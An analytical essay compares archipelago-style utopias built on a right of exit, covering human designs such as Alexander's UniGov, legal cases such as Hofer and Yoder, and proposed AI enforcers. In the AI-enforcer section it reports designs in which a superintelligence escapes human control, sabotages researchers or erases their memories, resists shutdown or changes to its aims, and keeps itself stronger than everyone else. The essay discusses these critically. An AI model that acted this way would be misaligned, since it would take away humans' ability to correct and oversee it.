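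Alexander still called UniGov "the perfect minarchist night watchman state", except for its duties concerning children and taxes. A minarchist wants the smallest possible government. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* goes further and describes UniGov's mandate as very narrow, consisting of the protection of exit. Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with the list of UniGov's duties. Nozick's state could repel invaders, stop a community from locking people in, and perhaps treat pollution as a kind of trespass. It could not tax people who are happy where they live to pay for plane tickets and ships for those who aren't. Nozick also thought that children should learn about other ways of life, but he did not design a course or have the state employ teachers for it.

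The mandate also grows as the essay goes on. Alexander first gives the army only one job, stopping invasions, but in the next paragraph he uses it against polluters. Later, while answering a worry about racial segregation, he mentions taxing richer communities to support poorer ones, which would be a tenth duty if he meant it as part of the design. Each addition has a sensible reason, which makes it hard to stop adding duties, because communities will keep finding new ways to trap people or harm each other.

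Some of the duties conflict. Bethel may shut out all foreign media, yet it must admit a UniGov teacher who teaches about the attractions of living elsewhere. The tax on leavers restores some of the cost that the free ticket removed. Alexander noticed that the tax might force a lesbian who had fled a conservative Christian town to keep funding it, so he suggested that UniGov could keep the money instead. The old community would then still lose money, and UniGov would earn some from certain departures. UniGov would also have to decide whether a family had left because it had lost its faith or because its youngest child had just finished school.

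UniGov burns a community's city and salts its fields if anyone there tries to keep a person from the embassy, threatens her family or uses even slight coercion to stop her from leaving. Alexander was probably exaggerating for effect, but he names no smaller penalty. If UniGov took the rule literally and Miriam's father barred the door, her mother and friends would lose their homes. Knowing this, Miriam might well not complain. A usable version would need fines and arrests, and therefore courts to decide who had done what.

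Free passage might also help people who never use it. Alexander asks how long factory owners could mistreat workers who could all leave, at public expense, for a communally owned factory down the road. The owners would probably let them unionise. This is Hirschman's point that exit can strengthen voice, and here it depends on the enforcer paying for travel.

The four designs compare as follows.

| Design | Enforcer | Duties | Help for leavers | Treatment of children | Penalty for blocking exit |
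|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework (1974) | A minimal state, or possibly no central authority | Prevent force, theft and fraud; enforce contracts; settle what leavers owe and may take | No general subsidy; compensation if the member's contract provides for it | Someone must make sure they learn about other ways of life | None specified |
| Kukathas's archipelago (2003) | Overlapping authorities with no hierarchy | Tolerate other communities; prevent physical restraint of leavers | None | The community decides | None specified |
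| Moldbug's Patchwork (2008) | Nobody above the realms | Each realm keeps its own contracts because it pays to | A contractual right to take one's assets to any realm that will accept them | Each realm decides | Loss of tourists, newcomers and property value |
| Alexander's Archipelago (2014) | UniGov, with a common army | The nine duties listed above | Free ticket, open capital, ships for founders | Child-rearing laws and a compulsory class | Destruction of the community |

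### Who would run UniGov?

Alexander does not describe how UniGov chooses its leaders or who can remove them. The most damaging criticism in the LessWrong post *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star* concerns this omission. The post asks who would join and command the army, and who would teach the compulsory class and write its curriculum. The communities pay for all this but have no say in it, which the post calls taxation without representation.

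Alexander's essay does contain a partial answer. He imagines the communities as intensely patriotic about the Archipelago, because UniGov protects their differences from an otherwise irresistible pressure to conform. Christians and atheists there would oppose each other only as Democrats and Republicans do, as members of one larger society. The critic points out that this passage begins "In my fantasy". Patriotism might lead people to pay their taxes, but it would not help them decide what to do if UniGov started to abuse its power.

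An assembly of all the communities could weaken the right of exit, although it seems the obvious repair and the design doesn't rule it out. Bethel is probably not the only community that would like its young people to stay at home. If enough of these communities voted together, they could close the embassies or reduce the compulsory class to ten minutes a year. The assembly would represent the communities' elders rather than the dissatisfied members and children who have the strongest interest in the right of exit.

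The same post argues that the communities would fall apart. People like strict rules for others more than for themselves, so anyone facing a punishment would sail off and found a new island, until each island held one or two people. Alexander's rules limit this, since UniGov gives a ship only to founders with enough supporters. The critic also weakens this argument by going on to claim that self-sustaining communities would have to be large to produce the goods people are used to, and that members would put up with oppression to keep those goods. The outcome would depend on how much the islands trade. People in a village of 300 could split from their neighbours over small differences if they could import medicine and machinery, but not if the village had to make everything itself.

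Large societies have other advantages that trade only partly replaces. A large city supports specialist hospitals and a wide choice of jobs, and a common language and technical standards become more useful as more people adopt them. Someone who leaves a big society for a small one that shares her values gives these things up, so she may sensibly prefer to stay and argue for change. The framework could preserve some of the benefits by setting standards for money, railways and communications throughout the archipelago. Many empires worked roughly like this, with common roads and law but varied local customs. But each shared standard leaves communities less to decide for themselves and gives UniGov more power.

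The critic opens with a broader argument, that a utopia has to apply to our world. Alexander needed a wizard and empty islands to make his work, so the critic concludes that nothing follows from it about real politics. One reader replied that no model transfers completely to reality, and that a model is useful if it brings out something important. The critic answered that if all dogs stood seven feet high, a law requiring every dog to have training would make sense, but we could not infer anything from that about the dogs we have. This comparison fits UniGov's duty to provide ships for founders, which are useless without unclaimed land, but not its duties to provide embassies, tickets and classes about life elsewhere, which don't depend on there being any.

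### New communities under existing states

Alexander doubted that anyone could build the Archipelago, and suggested moving a little way towards it through subcultures and online groups that set their own norms. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more practical proposal in *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025). He wants people to choose their communities, from internet forums to countries, instead of being born into them.

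Buterin's evidence comes from Zuzalu, a 2023 experiment that brought together about 200 people from groups interested in Ethereum, longevity, rationalism and AI for two months. Later gatherings of this kind grew shorter and more generic, and their plans for new forms of government and legal autonomy were dropped. Buterin now favours permanent sites, though he fears that these could become glorified coworking spaces. He expects "tribes" and "zones" to develop as separate projects. Tribes would experiment with culture, such as habits of work, learning and health that people can keep up only when those around them do the same. Zones would experiment with economic and political rules. He does not predict that most people will live in either.

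Buterin hopes that cultures will compete without violence and that people will have more places to go to escape persecution, but he does not propose a UniGov to guarantee either. Existing states remain the enforcers, each on its own territory and with its own mandate. A tribe that rents a few buildings is still under the law of the country around it, and a zone has only the autonomy its host country allows. Buterin therefore does not have to design a world government, but a member's right to leave is only as secure as the host country makes it.

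The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such communities would add much cultural variety. In Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix*, he distinguishes shallow cultural features, such as food and clothes, from deep ones, such as attitudes to family, fertility, death and war. Small groups can easily vary the shallow features, but the deep ones tend to vary only between much larger groups. Testing a new combination of deep features would take communities that last for generations, keep most of their children and shut out most outside influence. He thinks Buterin's communities are far too open for that. He is more hopeful about experiments with forms of government, where people can more easily see which change produced which result.

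If Hanson is right about deep culture, Alexander's enforcer would face the same difficulty. UniGov lets a community keep out foreign broadcasts, but it also sends a teacher to tell every child about the alternatives and offers each child a free ticket out. These duties do the most for a child who wants to leave, but they would also make it harder for a community to last the several generations that Hanson's experiments need.

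## What would an AI enforcer do, in the designs proposed so far?

Alexander's UniGov needs soldiers, teachers and embassy clerks, but he did not explain who would command them. Other writers, starting fourteen years before his essay, have given the whole job to a superintelligence. Their designs are all proposals or thought experiments, and most assume that someone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intended.

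### One operating system for the Solar System

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called his enforcer the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he explains the idea using Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people have become software. They live in "polises", computers a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds. The polises leave one another in peace, but Yudkowsky thought Egan had not explained why.

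If every new superintelligence founded its own polis, people could choose the one whose values they shared. Most polises would be harmless, but sooner or later somebody would create an aggressor, which would swallow everyone without impregnable defences. Yudkowsky compares creating one superintelligence after another to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If one in a hundred were an aggressor, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent after a hundred superintelligences and over 99 per cent after five hundred. The argument is weaker if the peaceful polises can join forces, as Alexander's communities do through their common army.

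Perfect defences would stop aggressors but allow what Yudkowsky called a "hell polis". A ruler with such defences could create trillions of minds in order to torture them, and nobody outside could stop it. That polis would hold more people than have ever lived on Earth, so Kukathas's otherwise fair point that a village's mistakes harm fewer people than a government's would not apply to it.

The Sysop is a single AI that underlies everything in the Solar System, much as an operating system underlies the programs on a computer. Communities could still run under their own rules, as "Sysop skins", though Yudkowsky doubted that the real future would look so familiar. People could do as they liked with the matter they owned, but an attempt to turn it into, say, a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail with something like an "illegal operation" error. Under the Sysop, Bethel would be unable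 to lock its gate, whereas UniGov punishes a town after it has trapped someone.

This mandate is much wider than a night-watchman's. One of Yudkowsky's short summaries of friendly behaviour included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and an enforcer that tried to eliminate involuntary stupidity would have reason to interfere with Bethel's school. The Sysop would also settle who owns what, which Nozick's utopian argument left open. Everyone alive at the start could choose between remaining on Earth and becoming software with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. Software people could copy themselves in seconds and divide their shares until each copy had almost nothing, so Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who creates a new mind should have to give it enough computing power to live on.

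Yudkowsky expected the AI to become the Sysop if its moral principles and the facts supported doing so, and he did not want programmers to order it to. If it found that no single entity can be trusted with power, or that people who hate Sysops would suffer more than the victims of hell polises, it would leave many independent civilisations alone. Yudkowsky's AI would also write its own mandate, whereas Nozick and Alexander wrote their enforcers' mandates themselves.

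Samantha Atkins had already criticized the idea on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. She argued that an AI could not wisely settle human conflicts without having experienced human life, and that an AI trained to model people well enough might acquire their troubles too. In *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP* (2000), which quotes her objections, Yudkowsky replied that humans have to share a feeling to understand it because they cannot inspect the workings of their own minds. He argued that an AI with the source code for an emotion could simulate it without being controlled by it.

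That is a reasonable answer about prediction, but Atkins was also asking about judgment. An AI might know exactly how Miriam's father will feel when she leaves without knowing how much his feelings ought to count. Atkins said moral questions are questions of fact only if the values beneath them are, and that two people who start from different assumptions can both be right. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a mind's central values might be arbitrary, and he responded to her point about disagreement by referring her to another of his essays.

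Atkins also thought that any intelligent system, evolved or not, would tend to rebel against people who controlled it and blocked its goals. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that an AI whose goal was to be friendly would remove the interference, not the people. He said the Sysop would therefore invent nanotechnology and make itself independent of human control, even without instructions to do so, because this followed from its goal. He was still working out its instructions, and said that finishing them at once would require dangerous shortcuts, mostly a temporary reliance on trustworthy humans.

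The 2001 paper defends this independence by arguing that power corrupts only humans, because abusing power helped some of our ancestors have more children and an AI has no such ancestry. This may well rule out greed, but an AI could still have a mistaken idea of friendliness. It would then regard the people trying to correct it as interference and remove their ability to do so, even without any desire for power.

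In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky later imagined a less permanent superintelligence, which would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and finally vanish when nobody needed it. He presented this only as his guess, which he would not program into the AI.

### Sectors, or a single prohibition

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) sketches twelve futures, including one with an AI that does nearly everything, one with an AI that does almost nothing, and one in which several superintelligences share the Earth and protect property but enforce no other rule. He doubts that the balance of power between those superintelligences would last, and points out that a psychopath could legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy. Yudkowsky's two problems therefore also arise without a single enforcer.

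Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" is an AI that rules everyone. It divides the Earth into sectors, including knowledge, hedonistic and wildlife sectors and many religious ones. Universal rules forbid harming people, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence. Sectors can add local rules, and some religious sectors have many while the libertarian sector has none. The AI carries out every punishment, because a human who punished another human would break the rule against harm.

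Moving is easier than in any of the human-run designs. Hypersonic transport takes people between sectors quickly, and the AI meets everyone's material needs, so nobody has to stay for a job or a farm. The AI teaches every child that other sectors exist and that she may move to them. Someone who breaks a local rule can choose between the prescribed punishment and permanent banishment. In Tegmark's example, two women fall in love in a sector that imprisons people for homosexuality. They can go to jail, or leave and never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. The AI is all-powerful but does not prevent this separation, and it causes the separation by enforcing the banishment.

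In Tegmark's scenario, rule-breakers who are not instantly executed go to a prison sector for retraining, and they have no right to leave it. Everyone wears a bracelet through which the AI can watch, sedate or kill them. People choose where to live, but the AI draws up the options, so in Nozick's terms this is a design device, not a filter. Some residents would like more say in shaping their society but keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Others want more children than it allows, or worry that their children will move to a sector they find immoral. Most people are content, but Tegmark expects a growing number to choose sectors that satisfy any wish, and many of those people to find their lives pleasant but pointless.

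The "Gatekeeper" would only prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence, and would interfere as little as possible in doing so. Humans would decide everything else. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, describes a world full of slightly subhuman robots in which technological progress is "forever stymied". Tegmark notes that this AI would not stop people from causing great suffering or even from going extinct. It would not open a gate for Miriam either. The valley could still run its own archipelago under a Gatekeeper, but human guards would have to enforce the right of exit, with all the difficulties they bring.

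An enforcer with a short mandate may still use harsh methods. Tegmark's Gatekeeper begins by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If researchers persist, it discourages them, distracts them and sabotages their work, perhaps by erasing their progress from their memories. Erasing a scientist's memory causes less disruption than an arrest, so an enforcer told to be unobtrusive has reason to prefer it, even though it leaves the scientist unaware of what happened and unable to object.

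Tegmark's "protector god" uses the same secrecy to promote human welfare in general. It makes small interventions and hides well enough that many people doubt it exists. One such intervention would have been giving Hitler a stroke in the 1930s. The AI is meant to preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny, and it leaves most decisions to them.

### A separate world for each person

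Even a very small community may contain people who want incompatible things. In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes avoiding this problem by giving each person a simulated world. He divides aligning AI with humanity into three parts: learning what each person values, combining those values, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes someone will solve the first. He thinks the second may be impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests, and cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on the limits of voting. Separate worlds would make it unnecessary to combine values, because no two people would have to live under the same rules.

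The person's world adjusts to what she wants, including hardship. She may be a king, a slave or a villain. The other inhabitants may be "philosophical zombies", characters who behave like people but feel nothing, so her cruelty would hurt nobody. If they did have feelings, each personal universe could become a small hell polis, and something outside would have to inspect it. Yampolskiy also allows people to visit one another's worlds, or to share one by accepting a common set of values. A shared world will suit each of them a little less well, so he gives them a "divorce" option, which is a right to exit the shared world.

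Yampolskiy claims that the arrangement is better for everyone except people who want others to get less of what they value. That exception is too narrow. Bethel's worshippers want a congregation of real believers, and Miriam's parents want their daughter, not a convincing copy. Neither wish is spiteful, but a private universe can satisfy these people only by deceiving them. Yampolskiy suggests that people should probably forget that they are in a simulation, to spare them the distress of believing that nothing around them is real. They then couldn't decide to leave unless something outside the simulation decided when to remind them.

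A superintelligence would still act as an enforcer in the physical world. It would serve as the "operating system" of base reality, sharing out computing resources and defending the simulations against saboteurs. Yampolskiy lists this role as a concern and leaves the security of the underlying machines to future work. He says that if one personal universe's AI fails, the damage stays inside that universe. Even if so, a failure in the operating system would reach all the universes at once, and their residents could not notice it.

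### A night-watchman for states

The most detailed proposal so far, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), gives an artificial superintelligence (ASI) a role in international politics. An alignment researcher wrote the post after spending a week thinking about what people should do with aligned AI if they make it. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had discussed a very similar idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022.

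The proposal assumes that several powers, such as the United States and China, are racing to build superintelligence and that the conflict is getting worse. It also assumes that within a year or two the world will go from humans making most important decisions without much AI help to having superintelligence, and that researchers have more or less learned how to train AIs they can trust. Such a world would be dangerous even with perfect alignment. If many people had powerful AIs, a small group could release an engineered virus. If only one country had them, its rivals might start a nuclear war while they still could. The proposal therefore calls for a treaty under which the leading powers jointly build one AI to keep the peace.

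The AI's central duty is to prevent invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, while national police continue to deal with ordinary murders. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would first warn it that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. The AI would have to monitor the world for such threats, as unobtrusively as it could. The proposal accepts that the powers might insist on exceptions. For example, China might refuse to join unless the treaty let it invade Taiwan, which the author would regret but might accept.

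The AI must also protect its own position. It would block the training of rival superintelligences, or audit them closely enough to be sure they would not do anything it was supposed to prevent. Because countries will want better AI, it would keep improving itself and raise the level of capability it considered safe. It might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy. It would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except by procedures agreed in advance. These duties make sense if nobody must be able to overpower the AI, but they also require it to remain stronger than everyone else for as long as it has the job, while trading with people it could easily coerce.

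The remaining duties concern bargains that people might later regret. The watchman would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. In the proposal's hypothetical example, England gives up its parts of Canada in 1700 in return for the rest of the Milky Way. The rulers who signed would not have represented later generations or understood what they were giving away. The watchman would also try to prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. Finally, it would forbid underhanded negotiation, including extortion. For instance, the United States could not threaten to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal.

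Several readers thought that these last duties went well beyond a night-watchman's. One pointed out that most negotiation involves using leverage, so a ban on underhanded tactics would be vague and unwelcome to almost every government. The same reader thought the space rule unnecessary because states ignore absurd old claims, as other countries did after Spain and Portugal divided the non-European world between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas. But those countries could ignore the treaty because they had ships of their own. A state that reached distant galaxies first, with machines that could defend them, might keep them even if no one else accepted its claim.

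The proposal takes its name from Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects individuals, but its AI mostly protects states from one another. If Bethel were a country, the AI would keep Port Mercer's army out, but it would not guarantee that Miriam could leave. It might even make her position worse, because a rescue party from Port Mercer would look like an invasion. The ban on permanent AI-run dictatorship might help her if Bethel became one, but just locking the border would probably not break the ban. An archipelago with this enforcer would therefore need somebody else to guarantee exit.

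According to the proposal, some version of the watchman would have three properties: no major power would want to stop it, it would protect humanity in the short run, and it would lock in almost nothing. The claim about short-run protection is the easiest to accept if the assumptions hold, because the watchman would be by far the most capable AI in the world and would keep its lead.

Broad support is harder to get. The powers would first sign a document listing the AI's duties, then inspect its training to check that nobody had hidden other loyalties in it. The author compares this to the drafting of the US Constitution, when the states compromised over the slave trade and their representation because they all wanted a union. The comparison gives some reason to hope that governments can reach a deal, but less reason to hope that its terms will be good. The people harmed by the compromise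 on the slave trade had no seat at the convention, and the people of Taiwan might be in a similar position.

One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* argued that war is now the last resort when talks fail, which shapes what each side can demand. If the AI bans war, something else has to determine what happens without an agreement. Existing property rights might serve on Earth, but nobody owns the galaxies. The powers might have to settle who gets them before building the AI, although the proposal was meant to postpone that question. Another commenter thought one country might launch a watchman alone during a brief technological lead, without any bargain.

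The claim about lock-in depends on the AI keeping the peace without deciding how to divide the universe. Some commenters did not believe that these two roles could be separated, and one called the plan a form of mass disempowerment and lock-in. The proposal acknowledges a smaller risk of lock-in, since a mandate that names the United States and China could preserve their privileges long after they had stopped mattering.

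### A resting place on the way to something better

The watchman is supposed to be temporary. Countries could later form a world government, if they did so without coercion, and decide with the help of much wiser AI advisers how to use the resources of space. The major powers could also change the AI's duties or retire it by consensus. Nozick, by contrast, saw his framework itself as the utopia. Some people would prefer to keep the watchman. One commenter recommended Tim Underwood's novel *The Accord*, in which a similar AI stays in charge permanently and the result looks much like an archipelago.

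In an essay for the research institute Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill calls a good stopping place of this sort a viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future without anyone having to know yet what that future is. A viatopia might have a very low risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, many futures still open, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. MacAskill does not say that an AI must provide these things. The stability is also in tension with keeping the future open, because an AI enforcer strong enough to guarantee it could also prevent society from taking the next step, even if the enforcer's mandate was meant to be temporary.

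Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, treats viatopia as the stage before a world of many cultures on Nozick's model. Unlike the watchman, this framework protects individuals by guaranteeing that they can leave a community and enter another. It also guarantees that dissatisfied groups can found new communities. If an illiberal regime traps its members, the world's governing institutions may need to intervene with targeted, non-violent measures. A parliament of AI representatives, one for each culture, would mediate disputes. Ramsahoye presents one version of this parliament as a variation on UniGov.

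Replacing UniGov's unexplained leaders with a parliament gives communities a say in the framework, but it has the same weakness as an assembly of elders. An AI that faithfully represents Bethel's culture will speak for the people who want to keep Miriam there. Nozick ruled out only imperialism by force, but Ramsahoye also worries that AI-made propaganda could let one culture convert all the others. If defences against it fail, expansionist cultures may have to be excluded or even eliminated. That would apply to Nozick's missionaries as well as his conquerors, and the enforcer would have to judge which ideas were spreading too well.

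The designs differ most in what they do for someone who wants to leave.

| Design | Mandate | Main powers | What people decide | Does it guarantee exit from a community? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop (2000–2001) | Prevent coercion and abuse of any mind | Control of all matter in the Solar System | What to do with their own share | Yes, if confinement counts as coercion |
| Benevolent dictator (2017) | Maximize human flourishing | Total surveillance, punishment, design of the sectors | Which sector to live in | Yes, except from prison |
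| Gatekeeper (2017) | Prevent a rival superintelligence | Persuasion, sabotage, erasing memories | Everything else | No |
| Personal universes (2019) | Run and protect one world per person | Control of the underlying computers | What their own world is like | Yes, from shared worlds |
| Night-watchman ASI (2025) | Keep peace between states and prevent lock-in | Disarming aggressors, blocking rival AIs | How each state runs itself | No |
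| Ramsahoye's framework (2026) | Protect exit and contain expansionist cultures | Mediation, targeted intervention | How each culture lives, within liberal minimums | Yes |

### Why give the job to an AI?

A human federation could in principle perform many of these duties. One commenter on the *night-watchman ASI* proposal compared it to the United States acting as world policeman while promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. The commenter suggested three ways an AI might do this better, but then doubted each one.

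An AI might make promises that others can rely on. A president who guarantees a small country's borders cannot bind her successor, but an AI with stable goals could keep the same promise for centuries. The commenter replied that states could already make very strong commitments, for example by agreeing to use nuclear weapons against anyone who broke a rule, but don't because they do not know what they want to commit to. Yet nobody would believe a threat to destroy a country over a border skirmish, just as nobody should expect UniGov to burn Bethel over one barred door. An AI that could disarm the offender without hurting anyone could credibly promise to act on small breaches too, though the states would still have to decide what to agree on.

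The AI might also be an impartial judge that nobody can bribe or frighten. The powers could then give it fairly vague rules and trust it to apply them sensibly. But they could have found reasonably impartial human judges long ago, and powerful states have rarely deferred to them. The commenter was not sure that even a perfectly aligned AI would judge better than a good human. Another reader described cases it would face, such as China sending police officers to Taiwan to make arrests, or a regional minority trying to secede after its government began killing its members. Even an impartial judge would have to decide whether Taiwan is a separate country before ruling on whether China had invaded it. In the valley, Bethel and Port Mercer might both trust the AI completely and still disagree about whether a lifelong oath is a contract.

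The commenter gave most weight to the last advantage, that an AI might not use its power for private ends. Human guards can take bribes, favour their relatives or keep what they learn about people for later use. Another reader pointed out that an AI inspector's memory could be wiped after each search, leaving only its report on the one thing it was looking for. But the first commenter guessed that human institutions could already have had similar safeguards and had failed to adopt them for other reasons. If governments did not want such safeguards for human inspectors, they may not want them for AI inspectors either.

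The AI might also have political values of its own. Researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others, which they call emergent misalignment. One commenter inferred that an AI trained to be a good watchman would also pick up many other values, and so would not be politically neutral. The finding does not show which values those would be, or how strongly they would affect the AI's decisions. But it weakens the argument that an AI would be impartial because it lacks human motives, since an AI with no cousins in Bethel and no use for its grain might still have views about how the town should live.

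## What makes a right of exit real?

An AI enforcer could prevent communities from blocking anyone's exit, and many people might still be unable to leave. Whether that would be a failure depends on what a right of exit requires. Kukathas requires only formal exit, which means that nobody stops a person from leaving, while his critics want realistic exit, which also requires that the person be able to manage it.

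### Can leaving be ruinous and still free?

Kukathas calls the right to leave an individual's only fundamental right, because every other right either derives from it or is granted by the community (quoted in Fagan, 2006, *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*). He also says that "the magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom" (quoted in *The Inviolable Conscience*, Mises Review, 2005). According to Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, Kukathas asks for little more than that people can leave without losing their lives and that a wider society is open to them.

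This is less callous than it sounds. If having more to lose by leaving made people less free, then people in a town whose members love one another, share their property and care for each other in old age would be less free than people in a miserable town that nobody would miss.

Econlib (2010) applied much the same reasoning to Amish women, who are poor by American standards and live under intense social pressure in patriarchal families. It concluded that they are just as free as other American women. It called their situation "objectionable, but far from awful", though threats of violence would make it a terrible crime. The problem with this view is that it has only one threshold, so a woman who would lose her children by leaving counts as just as free as one who would lose her place in the choir.

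Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who imagined an enormous archipelago with more good islands than anyone needs and quick, cheap travel between them. If leaving were that easy, he suggested, even egalitarians would have to accept an oppressive island as legitimate, out of respect for the people who chose to stay. Otsuka was testing convictions and had no actual regime in mind, but an AI enforcer might come close to building his archipelago. The claim that everyone can leave Bethel would then justify whatever Bethel does to the people who remain.

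Another political philosopher, Brian Barry, divided exit costs into three kinds in *Culture and Equality* (2001). Intrinsic costs are part of leaving itself. Someone who quits the Catholic Church, for example, can no longer receive its sacraments. Associative costs arise when other people use their own freedom, as when old friends stop calling. External costs are losses that the group has no right to impose, such as a man losing his job because his employer sacks him for leaving their church. Barry thought a liberal state should prevent or compensate for only the external costs.

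Barry's scheme answers the puzzle about the loving town, since what its members would lose is mostly intrinsic or associative. But the state may then have to ignore the worst loss. Miriam will probably mind her parents' silence more than losing the farm, but their silence is associative, and nobody can order them to talk to her without taking away their own freedom of association. Losing her share of the farm might be an external cost, but that depends on whether the farm was ever partly hers, so somebody has to decide who owns what before applying Barry's categories.

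### The people least able to leave

Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) argues that in communities that treat women badly, girls have the same formal right of exit as their brothers but a much smaller chance of using it. These communities tend to raise girls in ways that make leaving hard. They may take a girl out of school early, marry her young and teach her that her worth lies in serving a family. By the time she has good reason to leave, she may have several children and no income, and be unable to imagine herself living any other way.

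Zucker adds that women in such groups often lack the language skills and connections they would need outside. Zucker's example is a Bedouin woman in Israel who divorces her husband. Her own family may not support her, and under the Islamic law that applies to Muslims there, fathers gain custody of boys over seven and girls over nine.

The legal philosopher Leslie Green called people in this position internal minorities, or minorities within minorities. A small religious group may have little power against the state but a great deal over a dissenting member, so the dissenter may need rights against the group just as the group needs rights against the majority. Green also objected to treating members like customers who can shop elsewhere. Zucker reports that Green argued that even if staying showed consent to membership, it would not make every practice acceptable. Miriam's mother may stay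 in Bethel because she loves her husband, and put up with the all-male council to be with him.

Leaving a community may also require a person to give up her sense of who she is. Fagan draws on Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in the Hindustani community of the Netherlands. Dutch law lets them divorce like anyone else, but their religion forbids it, their parents would share the disgrace if they came home, and their standing as grown women depends on being married. Fagan distinguishes this obstacle from an outright ban and from a threat of banishment, both of which the usual theories of exit recognise. He argues that the right of exit does not address the obstacle facing a woman who can leave only by changing who she is.

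He sometimes goes further and says that such women effectively cannot leave. But one wife he quotes calls the honour she must uphold "false", so she could plainly judge the culture that formed her. Fagan accepts that testimony like hers shows that some women can reflect on their lives and change them. Losing her identity looks more like a severe harm that money cannot make up for than something that makes leaving impossible.

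Okin's remedy was to enforce individual rights inside the group, even for women who say they don't want them. Zucker objects that this treats women as victims who cannot make real choices, and that few of them gain anything when the state jails their relatives. Okin's remedy would also defeat the purpose of an archipelago, because if the enforcer made Bethel, Fallow and Port Mercer equally liberal, people would have little to choose between. A realistic right of exit must therefore require less than equality inside each community.

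The political theorist William Galston tried to say how much less. Zucker lists his four conditions:

- Knowledge: the person is aware of other ways of life.
- Capacity: she can assess her own tradition in the light of them.
- Psychological freedom: nobody has brainwashed her.
- Fitness: she could take part in another way of life if she chose one.

The theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev asks for less schooling than Galston does. He thinks children need basic reading, mathematics and science, decent food and health care, freedom from physical abuse, some chance to socialise, and the knowledge that a mainstream society exists. Oddly, he justifies exit by the value of personal autonomy, while Galston wants the more demanding education despite ranking diversity above autonomy.

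Miriam has heard of Port Mercer and can argue about scripture with anyone, so she seems to have knowledge and capacity. Her fitness is doubtful, because nobody outside Bethel needs her training. There may be no agreed answer on whether she meets the psychological condition. People in Bethel would say she had a devout upbringing, and plenty of people in Port Mercer would call it brainwashing.

### The Hutterites who left with nothing

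*Hofer v. Hofer*, a 1970 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, exposes a gap in Galston's list. Hutterites are Christian farmers who live in colonies and own everything in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled two men who had joined another church. The men, who had worked there all their lives, sued for a share of its assets. The court refused, holding that the colony's rules bound them and gave former members no claim. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, reasoning that freedom of religion includes the freedom to give up a religion, and that people born in the colony could hardly use that freedom if it meant losing everything they had.

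The case easily passes Kukathas's test, since nobody was holding the men. They arguably meet Galston's conditions too. They knew of another faith, had judged their own against it, were evidently not brainwashed, and could farm. They lacked money, but Galston's conditions don't include it. Barry's categories don't settle the case either. The loss looks external if the colony is a farming business, as Pigeon thought. But Hutterites believe that God requires common ownership, so giving each member a cashable share would change their religion as well as the colony's finances.

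The men had also not asked to leave. The colony expelled them after they changed their beliefs. Zucker wants to widen the idea of exit to cover such people. She argues that exit comes in degrees, from dropping a single practice to leaving altogether, and that a woman who stays should not have to submit to everything. She cites Angela Campbell's study of a polygamous community in British Columbia, where wedding ceremonies had begun to look more like ordinary Canadian ones. Her account describes real life better than a choice between obeying and leaving, but guaranteeing partial exit would take away much of what an archipelago promises. If Miriam could stop attending worship and keep her house in Bethel, Bethel would no longer be a town where everyone worships.

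So communities need some power to expel, and that power can undermine the right to leave. A later Hutterite case, *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), shows how. In the colony's view, Hofer had removed himself from membership. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's judgment, the colony's lawyers wrote to him and two others that they were expelled and had to leave before the date set for a higher church court. The court found for Hofer because the colony had not given him proper notice. An enforcer would face the same tactic. If it made communities pay people who leave but not people they expel, Fallow could save money by expelling anyone preparing to leave, so the enforcer would have to treat both groups the same.

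### Amish schools and the 85 per cent

The best-known American case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), concerns education. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but two Old Order Amish fathers and one from a related church kept their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after the eighth grade. The US Supreme Court sided with the parents in an opinion that Teaching American History reproduces.

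The justices disagreed about whose freedom was at stake. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, wrote that "the children themselves have constitutionally protectible interests" (Foster 2009, *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*). He thought the wishes of Frieda Yoder, one of the pupils, should decide her case. Justice Potter Stewart answered that nothing in the record showed any child disagreeing with her parents, but that is weak evidence, because Frieda was the only child who had testified. Justice Byron White made the point that matters most for exit, which is that many Amish children leave the faith as adults and must then make their way in the larger world like everyone else (Morgan 1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*).

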